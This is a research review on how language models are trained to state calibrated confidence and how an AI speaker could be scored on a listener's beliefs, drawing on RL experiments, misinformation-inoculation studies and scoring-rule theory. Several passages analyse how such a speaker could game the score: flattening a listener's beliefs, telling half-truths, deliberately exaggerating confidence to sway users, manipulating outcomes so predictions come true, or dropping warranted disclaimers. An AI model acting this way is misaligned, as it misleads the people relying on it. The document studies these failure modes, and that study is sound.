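The training signal towards a number is proportional to how often the model already says it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as 90% in 99 attempts out of 100 and as 40% in the other one. The expected Brier penalty is 0.49 for saying 90% and 0.24 for saying 40%, which is 0.2475 below the model's average penalty. The signal in favour of 40% is therefore 0.01 × 0.2475, or about 0.0025. If the model said the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.0625, about 25 times as strong. With eight attempts per question, there is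 a 92% chance that the model never says 40%.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the targets were 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. They then chose the same number of examples for each target value, so that low confidences were as common as high ones. The model learned its confidence from all the examples, but learned reasoning only from those with right answers.

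Adding this stage to RLCR reduced the average ECE on eight maths benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. It also improved both measures for four other training methods, on the maths benchmarks and on eight benchmarks of general questions. Used by itself, the stage reduced ECE on the general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 and improved the Brier score from 0.452 to 0.292, but it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's probabilities became more accurate overall but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

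These benchmark results also qualify the finding that RLCR leaves discrimination unchanged. AUROC stayed flat in the training run that Wang and colleagues tracked, but RLCR's average AUROC on the maths benchmarks was 0.824, against 0.719 for the untrained model. The full CoCA method reached 0.807, although the simplified version had collapsed in Finlay and colleagues' experiment. Of the five methods, only C3RL reduced AUROC on the maths benchmarks, from 0.719 to 0.684, while its ECE also fell.

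Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, but found that its confidences moved to the extremes of the scale. A model that outputs only 5% or 95% can still discriminate by sorting answers into two groups, but it can't express any confidence in between. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard maths competition, ECE fell from 0.665 to 0.134, while AUROC rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. Averaged over five benchmarks, however, AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.753.

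Ma and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a conflict between the two rewards. An overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises its already excessive confidence. They therefore applied the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the confidence reward only to the stated number. They also based the confidence target partly on the model's success rate over several attempts, because a single right or wrong answer is a noisy signal. With these changes, AUROC on the same competition was 0.951 and ECE was 0.130.

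### An agent that learned how often it fails

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied agents that take many steps to complete a task and, at each step, state the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and rewarded the agent with variants of the Brier score. Each variant added a term that discouraged extreme confidences or encouraged varied ones.

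Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. Training lowered the average confidence to between 8% and 16%, depending on the variant, and ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara attributes much of this to "the agent learning the base rate". The Brier score supports this, since it fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, and an agent that always said 5.7% would have scored 0.054. Always giving that answer would achieve about 95% of even the best variant's improvement.

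The agent also learned to discriminate better. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara focuses on these early steps because long attempts tend to fail, so over whole attempts an agent could get a high AUROC just by becoming less confident as each attempt went on. Here too, most of the improvement in the Brier score could have come from learning the base rate. About 20% of the early steps belonged to successful attempts, and always saying 20% would have achieved about three-quarters of the best variant's gain.

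To see what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared different tasks, then several attempts at the same task. The agent had become better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a successful attempt at a task from a failed one. This resembles the listener who knew that claims about drugs are more often true than claims about diets, but couldn't tell one drug claim from another. In a second simulated environment, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones, though only in the early steps.

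Hathidara also compared rewards and training methods using recorded attempts at an online shopping task. Six rewards, ranging from the Brier score to a score based only on the order of the confidences, all led to an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. The training method mattered more. With one fixed reward, GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while a closely related method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, reached 0.80 and 0.88. A model trained with a third method never learned to state its confidence in a readable form and stayed at 0.50. The reward favoured the same behaviour in every run, so the scores differed because the training methods led to different behaviour.

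### Why the average is easier to learn

In all these rewards, correcting the average confidence can earn more than telling answers apart, and it requires less knowledge. A simple model shows why. Suppose a model's confidence in each answer is $a + bx$, where $x$ is some clue to whether the answer is right, such as how familiar the topic is, scaled so that its average is zero. The expected Brier score is then

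$$(a-m)^2 + m(1-m) + b^2\operatorname{Var}(x) - 2b\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$$

The first term is the squared error in the average confidence. The model can remove it by changing only $a$, which is the same for every answer, and every question gives evidence about which direction to change it. The last two terms depend on the clue. If the clue's correlation with being right is $\rho$, the best choice of $b$ reduces the score by $m(1-m)\rho^2$.

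Suppose half of the answers are right and the model starts by saying 90% every time. Lowering its average confidence to 50% improves the Brier score by 0.4² = 0.16. If the best available clue has a correlation of 0.3 with being right, using it perfectly improves the score by only another 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225, about a seventh as much, and the model must first find the clue. A strictly proper score rewards both improvements, so a model that trained for long enough and kept trying different numbers should eventually make both. But training might end before then, or the model might have settled on a single number, leaving it no other numbers whose scores it could compare.

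When a model's stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, users who filter out errors also lose many right answers. In the simulation described earlier from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reach a 5% error rate. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The paper finds that published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. If a model always states the same confidence, users can only keep all of its answers or discard them all.

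### From a model's confidence to a listener's

None of these experiments rewarded calibration alone. Each reward also gave the model some incentive to distinguish between cases, yet discrimination improved little or not at all in some models. The uninformative solution should be more common when a speaker is rewarded only for reducing a listener's REL or ECE, because that reward provides no such incentive.

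The difference in difficulty probably carries over to language models too. A speaker can use one general remark, such as "claims like these are often wrong", in every conversation, but it needs information about each claim to help someone tell true claims from false ones. A speaker in training would therefore probably learn to make the general remark first.

But a general remark that makes an overconfident listener less sure can correct their confidence and keep the distinctions they make. We can't tell from the experiments whether a speaker would learn to make this kind of remark or one that moves every belief to 50%. A model chooses its own stated confidence, but a speaker can't choose how listeners react, and listeners may have their own reasons for what they believe. Most of the models also had little discrimination to lose when training began.

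A speaker that fails to teach a listener anything new only misses a possible reward, but under the Brier score, a speaker that erases a distinction the listener already makes well immediately loses reward. The training results therefore apply best to listeners who are overconfident and know only a little, like the one whose two groups of claims were 55% and 45% true. Making that listener vague achieved almost all of the possible improvement, so a speaker that learned to do this would gain little more from learning a better strategy.

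## Experiments on people's beliefs

People usually know something before a conversation begins, so an attempt to improve their beliefs can also make those beliefs worse. Psychologists have studied this risk by testing whether training against false news improves people's discrimination, meaning their ability to tell false reports from true ones, or only lowers their confidence in everything they read. None of these experiments involved rewarding an AI for a person's calibration. Other experiments measure what people believe after reading an AI's answers.

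### Discrimination and suspicion

Signal detection theory separates better judgement from greater suspicion. It assumes that each headline gives a reader an impression of how true it is, and that true headlines tend to seem truer than false ones. The reader calls a headline true if the impression reaches a certain threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of true and false headlines, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false", and depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

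Suppose the averages are one standard deviation apart and the impressions follow bell curves. A reader whose threshold is halfway between the averages accepts 69% of true headlines and rejects 69% of false ones. If the reader raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, they accept 50% of true headlines and reject 84% of false ones. A researcher who tests only false headlines would see an improvement. But the reader's discrimination is the same, and their accuracy on an even mix of true and false headlines has fallen from 69% to 67%. If nine headlines in ten are true, it has fallen from 69% to 53%.

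In most news experiments, readers rate each headline from 1 to 7 instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can treat each point on the scale as a threshold for accepting a headline, and plot the share of true headlines a reader accepts against the share of false ones at each threshold. The area under the resulting curve, called the AUROC, is 0.76 in this example wherever the reader puts the threshold.

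Many researchers have instead subtracted the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show how this can mislead. They model readers whose impressions of true and false headlines are always one standard deviation apart, and vary only how the readers use the rating scale. The difference in average ratings is 1.00 for readers who use the whole scale, 1.18 for stricter readers and 2.18 for readers who mostly choose 1 or 7, but the AUROC varies by only 0.019. Higham compares this to his own marking of essays, which became stricter after he moved from Canada to Britain, where marks are lower, although he hadn't changed his mind about which essays were better.

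### Games against false news

In Bad News, a free browser game, players play a fake news creator who tries to gain followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden based the game on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation helps people resist the real thing later. Go Viral! is a similar but shorter game about COVID-19. In early tests, people trusted false headlines less after playing.

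Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. They calculated each player's AUROC before and after the game, along with a measure of response bias that runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false. The table gives some of their results.

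| Group | People | AUROC before | AUROC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, smaller controlled study | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Comparison group for that study | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, controlled study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Comparison group, who played Tetris | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

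Eight groups in the reanalysis played one of the two games. Seven became significantly more inclined to call headlines false, but only three improved significantly at telling true headlines from false ones. One of those three was the Go Viral! group in the table, and the people who played Tetris improved almost as much. In another of the three, which had 1,771 players, AUROC rose by only 0.01.

The third was the large survey, which used two true headlines, both about major news events, and three false ones that the researchers had invented. Players already gave the true headlines very high ratings before the game. A reader who became stricter would reject more of the invented headlines but still accept the two well-known true ones. That fits the results, since players accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that when the true and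 false headlines are comparable, the games make people more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false.

A study of 1,002 people in India seemed to be an exception, because their discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played Bad News. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. AUROC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Scepticism didn't change significantly either. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one.

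Other kinds of intervention can also make people more sceptical of true information. Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, cites an independent 2024 experiment with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States, five of the six kinds of post reduced belief in false claims, and four reduced belief in true ones. Tips for spotting biased news made people slightly more doubtful of true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to detect.

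This experiment is weaker evidence about discrimination than about scepticism, because the researchers compared average ratings, the method that Higham and colleagues criticise. By that measure, the fact-checks in the United States widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, while the other posts did not. All the American effects had disappeared a week later.

### A larger analysis with the opposite result

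*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. It found that both games and short videos improved discrimination, and that people did not become more sceptical overall. Van der Linden, who helped design Bad News, is a co-author. Stafford points out that all the data come from the research group that promotes these interventions. If its experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs, then they are less convincing than 33 independent experiments would be. He still moved towards thinking that inoculation works, partly because the team preregistered the analysis and published its data and code. The critics are also a small group, and they have been developing a rival training method.

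The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results, AUROC rose in seven of the eight groups that played a game and stayed the same in the eighth. The average rise, counting each group equally, was 0.02, compared with almost nothing in the five comparison groups. An improvement that small is hard to detect in a study of 96 people but much easier in one of 37,025. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also calculated a separate AUROC for each person, and someone who rates two true and three false headlines provides only six pairs to compare. Simchon and colleagues instead used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects for all the people and experiments together and so makes better use of limited data about each person.

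The disagreement about scepticism is harder to explain. On the same rough average, response bias rose by 0.15 among people who played a game and 0.04 among those who didn't. Simchon and colleagues included videos, which may make people less suspicious than the games do. The definition of bias may also matter. Suppose training makes false headlines seem less true but doesn't change how true headlines seem. Our reader might then accept 69% of true headlines, as before, but only 16% of false ones. Discrimination has risen from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, but the reader also says "false" more often. A common measure of bias counts this as greater scepticism, so analysts who define bias differently could describe the same improvement differently.

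*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, supports the critics. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they rated as true, but no better at telling true from false. Financial incentives did improve this ability, and they did not make people stricter. This suggests that people sometimes know more than their ratings show, and that a trainer who wants to measure a listener's beliefs may need to pay the listener for accuracy.

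Training that includes feedback may also do better. Seabrooke and colleagues note that adding feedback exercises to Bad News has improved discrimination, though only slightly. They suggest that the game fails because it teaches people to spot signs of falsehood but hardly mentions signs of truth, and because some of the signs it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. Overall, the games probably improve discrimination a little at best, and the evidence of increased scepticism is stronger for them than for inoculation in general.

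### How scepticism differs from coarsening

A sceptical person lowers their probability for every claim, while a vague person gives every claim the same probability. Suppose a perfectly calibrated listener gives 80% to half of a set of claims and 20% to the other half. If a speaker makes them more sceptical, so that they say 65% and 5%, REL rises from 0 to 0.0225 and the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825. Their resolution and AUROC stay the same, and they could recover their old probabilities by adding 15 percentage points to each new one. If the speaker instead makes them vague, so that they say 50% for every claim, they can't recover their old probabilities, but REL stays at 0. A reward for calibration would therefore penalise the speaker for making this listener sceptical but not for making them vague.

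Suspicion can reduce resolution when people have to make a yes-or-no judgement. In the earlier example with an even mix of headlines, raising the threshold reduces the resolution of the reader's "true" and "false" answers from 0.037 to 0.033. A reader suspicious enough to call every headline false would have a resolution of zero. But AUROC did not fall in any of the eight groups that played a game, so these studies show that people can become more doubtful without learning much, not that they lose knowledge. The added doubt would be only the first half of what a speaker causes when it makes a listener vague.

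Whether extra suspicion improves people's calibration depends on how suspicious they already are, and it doesn't help those who already doubt too much true news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 303 results from 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, but in 203 they made more errors about true news than about false news.

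The choice of test items could hide this harm from a trainer. False headlines made up three of the five items in one Bad News test, six of eight in another and seven of nine in a third, so someone who rejected every headline would have been right 60% to 78% of the time. A speaker trained on material like this could improve a listener's calibration on those headlines by persuading them that most news is false, but the listener would then be badly calibrated about ordinary news, most of which is true. The language model that learned to state 80% confidence on maths problems made a similar mistake when it kept stating 80% for obscure facts.

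### What people think an AI knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between a model and the people reading its answers. The calibration gap is the difference in their calibration, and the discrimination gap is the difference in their AUROC. The study had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers. The researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged from low to high, so a reader who trusted every answer would often be wrong. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19.

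In a second experiment, with 179 of these people, the researchers changed the explanations. Each one began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some contained only that statement. The researchers assigned these styles without regard to the model's real confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording and was highest when the model was described as sure, although the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

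Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This is a simulation, since nobody talked to a model that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between the three levels after collecting the data, but the result didn't depend much on them. It is consistent with the small test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers from a trained model.

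People trusted the models too much on multiple-choice questions, so a model that began every answer with "I am not sure" would probably also have improved their calibration, but not their discrimination. The matched wording improved both because it varied with the model's confidence.

Better beliefs about the answers didn't help people give better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Even with matched wording, people's answers were no more accurate, because someone can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which other answer is right. That knowledge would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

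Like the listeners in the training experiments, these people had little knowledge of their own to lose.

### Learning to interpret an AI's confidence

People who use the same AI repeatedly can learn what its confidence means. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, then saw an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the guess was right and were then told immediately if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could learn only from the stated confidence and the feedback. The AI was right half of the time. Depending on the group, its stated confidence was well calibrated, too high, too low or reversed. In the reversed group, low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

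| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong guesses. By the end, they accepted only 19% of its wrong guesses and 92% of its right ones. Miscalibration in one direction therefore did little lasting harm.

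Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person believes it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts both in proportion to how wrong they were. For people with the overconfident AI, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while $w$ rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8, so they trusted the AI less overall but became much better at using the differences between its statements. When a typical person saw 60%, their belief that the AI was right fell from about 70% at the start to about 32% by the end. When they saw 90%, it rose from about 85% to 99%.

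Such learning lets a listener correct for a speaker who exaggerates, but it can't help if the speaker is vague. If $c$ is the same every time, the formula gives the same $v$ every time, whatever the person's values of $b$ and $w$, so the listener can't recover distinctions that the speaker never expresses.

Some listeners became vague in another way with the reversed AI. In that group, 44% of people did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Their average $w$ ended at 0.01, so they gave nearly the same probability to every guess, even though the AI's confidence was highly informative when read backwards.

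The usual ECE would not penalize someone who gave every guess a 50% chance, but the version Li and Steyvers used would. They grouped the guesses by the AI's stated confidence instead of the person's belief, and compared how often people trusted the AI in each group with how often it was right. A person who always said 50% would have a large error in nearly every group.

The conditions were unusually favourable for learning. People got immediate feedback 50 times in a row, and someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and they ask about many subjects, so the chatbot's confidence may mean different things from one subject to another.

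### Advice that exaggerates on purpose

Without feedback, people can end up with better beliefs when an adviser exaggerates. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) studied four tasks, including matching a painting to its period and detecting sarcasm. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice, and could then move the marker. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. The researchers told participants the accuracy rate but not whether any particular answer was right.

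People changed their answers only about half the time. Advice raised their accuracy from 64% to 76% on paintings, but only from 73% to 76% on sarcasm. On all four tasks, they would have done better by always following the advice.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker, and another to predict how far. They then searched for the way of presenting the advice that would make people's final answers best. If the AI gives its preferred answer log-odds of $a$, the displayed confidence is

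$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha a+\beta)}}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and the AI never shows less than 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The search favoured advice that was more confident than the evidence justified, and this advice improved people's final judgements in tests with new participants.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. The method also depends on people continuing to underuse advice. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, so people who get feedback would probably stop responding to the exaggerated confidence as intended.

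### Scoring the listener instead of the speaker

The dot experiment and the advice experiment both show that a speaker's calibration is a poor measure of its listener's beliefs. People can be well informed even when the AI they listen to is overconfident, and they can ignore half of what a calibrated AI says. This strengthens the case for scoring the listener's beliefs directly.

But such a score also rewards a speaker for exaggerating to people who underreact to advice, and for sounding too cautious to people who overreact. A legitimacy criterion based only on the listener's final beliefs would allow both. An exaggeration that corrects one person's caution will mislead another who takes the number at face value, so a speaker that learns what works on average will correct some listeners and mislead others. Separately requiring the speaker to state its own confidence honestly would prevent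 this, but it would leave some listeners with less accurate beliefs.

The timing of the measurement also matters. People with the overconfident AI were barely better than chance after ten trials, but they were as accurate as people with the standard AI after 50. A trainer who scored their beliefs early would have penalised the AI for a problem that listeners soon overcame. For the American participants, scores taken just after they saw the posts about misinformation would have included changes that disappeared within a week.

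## Whether a single accuracy score closes the gap

The obvious fix is to score the listener's beliefs with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, which measures both calibration and discrimination. This puts the earlier example's four outcomes in the right order. The speaker gets the most reward for informing the listener, slightly less for informing them but leaving them overconfident, and much less for only correcting their confidence, and it loses reward for making them vague. A speaker that maximizes its reward will therefore inform people if it can. But if a legitimacy criterion instead uses the score as a test and permits any change that improves it, a speaker can still make some listeners vague.

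### Passing a test and maximising a score

Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.99 to half of a set of claims and 0.01 to the other half, but only 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are true. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3921. If a speaker persuades them to give every claim 0.5, the score improves to 0.25, although the listener no longer distinguishes the two groups. If the speaker instead persuades them to say 0.6 and 0.4, the score improves to 0.24. A test that only requires the score to improve permits both changes. A speaker that maximises the score would choose the second, but only 0.01 of the 0.1521 improvement comes from preserving the distinction.

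Someone who gives every claim the base rate has a Brier score equal to UNC so, by the decomposition, flattening a listener's beliefs to the base rate improves the score exactly when REL is larger than RES. Here REL is 0.1521 and RES is 0.01. This can also happen to listeners who know a fair amount. A person who is certain about every claim and right 74% of the time has a Brier score of 0.26. If half of the claims are true, a speaker could erase everything this person knows about individual claims and improve the score to 0.25.

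The last 0.01 is also hard to learn from. If the outcomes are independent, flattening's advantage over saying nothing exceeds twice its standard error after about 46 claims, but honest recalibration's advantage over flattening takes about 384 claims to reach that threshold. A speaker in training would probably discover flattening first, as several models did with their own confidence, and would then have little left to gain from honest recalibration.

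The test also permits half-truths. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, discuss an imaginary species whose females live on land, in water or in both. A male starts with a probability of one third on each type. He then hears a signal that means "land or both" from a female who lives in both, and moves to one half on each of those two. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of anything false, as this one does. Fallis and Lewis think his definition is too broad, and that being misled means ending up further from the truth. Summed over the three types, the male's squared error falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so he is better informed. But the female gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The test doesn't account for what she held back, because it compares his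 beliefs only with the ones he started with.

### True information that lowers the score

The test can be too strict in single cases. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) models a physicist's beliefs before the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887. Physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, which either stood still or moved along with the Earth. The physicist gives each of these hypotheses 48% and the truth, that there is no ether, 4%. The experiment rules out the stationary ether, so the physicist now gives about 8% to no ether and 92% to the moving ether. The squared error, summed over the hypotheses, rises from 1.38 to 1.69 because most of the probability taken from the stationary ether went to the moving ether, which is also false.

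The true hypothesis doesn't have to be unlikely. In another of their examples, a scientist gives a 5% probability to the MMR vaccine contributing to autism, 45% to other environmental causes, and 50% to no environmental cause. They take the second to be true. When studies rule out the vaccine, the scientist's error rises from 0.555 to 0.562. A rule that every conversation must improve the listener's score would forbid a speaker from telling this scientist about those studies.

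Lewis and colleagues conclude that accuracy, at least as the Brier score measures it, can't be all that matters about beliefs. The usual reply is that updating on evidence improves a person's *expected* accuracy, even if it sometimes makes their actual accuracy worse. Lewis and colleagues accept the mathematics but find it odd to describe a successful experiment as an unlucky accident. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park answers an earlier form of the argument and calls its conclusions "somewhat hasty".

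The usual reply is probably good enough for a trainer if the test applies to an average over many conversations. Suppose the physicist's probabilities are well calibrated across many questions like this one. Once the stationary ether is ruled out, the moving ether is true in 12 cases out of 13. The error falls from 0.50 to about 0.01 in those 12 cases and rises in the other one.

However, averaging creates a loophole. A speaker could teach a listener about 50 financial claims, improving their Brier score on those from 0.17 to 0.0475, and make them vague about 50 medical claims, worsening their score on those from 0.17 to 0.25. The average over all 100 improves to about 0.149, so the speaker passes a test based on the average. A speaker trying to get the best average score has no reason to do this unless something else rewards the medical vagueness, but one that only has to pass can do it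 for any reason.

Maximising has a different weakness, because the speaker may be able to change the facts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scores can reward an expert for manipulating the world when predictions influence what happens. Suppose a student has an even chance of passing an exam. The best expected Brier score for a belief about the result is then 0.25. If the speaker convinces the student that they will fail, and they stop studying, the score can improve to nearly zero. Chan also constructs a simple class of scores that removes this incentive within the paper's model.

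### Why discrimination can't be the only target

Rewarding discrimination alone would not be enough, because RES, which measures it, depends only on how often the claims in each group are true, not on the probabilities the listener gives them. A listener who says 0.1 about the claims that are 80% true and 0.9 about those that are 20% true has the same RES, 0.09, as one who says the reverse. Their Brier score is 0.65, worse than the 0.25 they would get if they knew nothing and said 0.5 about every claim.

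Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers someone who, like the person in Joyce's example, takes every truth to be false and every falsehood to be true. Anyone who knew this could learn the truth by reversing the person's opinions, but wouldn't want to make decisions using the opinions as they stand. RES measures how useful a person's beliefs are to somebody who knows how to reinterpret them, but a speaker is supposed to help the person who holds them.

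AUROC would reveal the reversal, since the reversed listener scores 0.2, but it doesn't depend on how high the probabilities are. If half the claims are true, someone who gives every true claim 99% and every false one 98% has a perfect AUROC of 1 but a Brier score of 0.48.

### Belief misalignment

Plain distance from the truth does depend on the probabilities themselves but, as with the rain forecasts, it rewards unjustified certainty. On claims that are 80% true, moving a belief from 0.8 to 1 cuts the mean distance from 0.32 to 0.20, while the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. If a share $r$ of the claims is true and the listener gives each of them $x$, the mean distance is

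$$r(1-x)+(1-r)x = r+(1-2r)x$$

This is a straight line in $x$, so it is always lowest at one end, at certainty that the claims are true if most are, or certainty that they are false if most aren't. Squaring the errors fixes this, but Levinstein points out that taking the square root of the summed squares brings the problem back. Under that measure, someone who gives 90% to a claim and 10% to its negation expects to do better by saying 100% and 0%.

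The belief misalignment measure of Abdulhai and colleagues uses plain distance. In symbols, with $b_i$ and $b_i'$ for the listener's belief about fact $i$ before and after the conversation, and $n$ for the number of things the speaker said, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i|y_i-b_i'|-\sum_i|y_i-b_i|\Big)$$

A positive value means the speaker moved the listener's beliefs away from the facts. The table uses the same distance to measure changes in the beliefs of the listeners described earlier.

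| Change | Brier score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 corrected to 0.8 / 0.2 (groups 80% and 20% true) | 0.170 → 0.160 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| The same listener flattened to 0.5 | 0.170 → 0.250 | 0.26 → 0.50 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 inflated to 0.99 / 0.01 (groups 95% and 5% true) | 0.048 → 0.049 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 corrected to 0.6 / 0.4 (groups 60% and 40% true) | 0.392 → 0.240 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
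| The same listener flattened to 0.5 | 0.392 → 0.250 | 0.40 → 0.50 |

Distance blocks flattening in both cases, including the one the Brier test allows. But it also treats both honest corrections as deception and counts making the well-informed listener too sure as an improvement.

This fault does little harm when the speaker knows the facts, as the speakers in these tasks do. The formula accepts any probability, but in their published prompt the researchers ask the model that reads the conversation for a single integer, and their worked examples record every belief as 0 or 1. Distance and squared distance are equal for those values, so the fault disappears. But the measure then can't register lost confidence. A speaker could take a listener from 95% to 55% on a true claim without changing the recorded belief.

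Belief misalignment works well as a measure when a listener gives up a true belief altogether. In one example, a patient starts a conversation about energy levels with correct beliefs about all five relevant facts. The nutritionist hedges about one of them, and the patient ends up wrong about two. Belief misalignment is 0.33, while measures applied to single remarks show no falsehood and almost no deceptiveness. In another example, an honest seller corrects a buyer's two mistakes in three remarks, and belief misalignment is −0.67.

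The evidence that the measure matches human judgement is not decisive. Its correlation with people's ratings is 0.79, only a little above the 0.74 for the older measure, which ignores the direction of belief changes. With 60 dialogues, chance could put the first figure anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.87. Since the facts in these tasks were settled, the ratings also don't show whether people would consider it deceptive to correct someone's overconfidence.

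Caveats may also worsen a speaker's score. When the researchers told models to be truthful, belief misalignment sometimes rose. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the nutrition task it rose from 0.33 to 0.62, though for GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.44 to 0.37. The researchers attribute Llama's increase to excessive disclaimers. If they are right, a speaker trained to lower this measure would learn to leave disclaimers out, whether or not they were warranted.

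Switching to a proper score wouldn't remove the need to measure the listener's beliefs accurately. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader with rewards based on the beliefs a simulated listener reports, and warns that the reward is only as faithful as the simulated listener's calibration.

### The exchange rate between the two virtues

Strictly proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error, and therefore in when they count vagueness as an improvement. Bröcker points out that a proper score can rank the more informative of two forecasts lower if that forecast is unreliable enough.

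Suppose a listener says 0.99 about a group that is 80% true and 0.01 about a group that is 20% true. If a speaker flattens both beliefs to 0.5, the Brier score worsens from 0.196 to 0.25, but the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, improves from 0.93 to 0.69. An accuracy test would therefore rule out the change if it used the Brier score but not if it used the logarithmic score. For the listener whose groups were 60% and 40% true, flattening achieves 93% of the possible improvement in the Brier score, 98% in the logarithmic score, and 88% in the spherical score, a third common choice.

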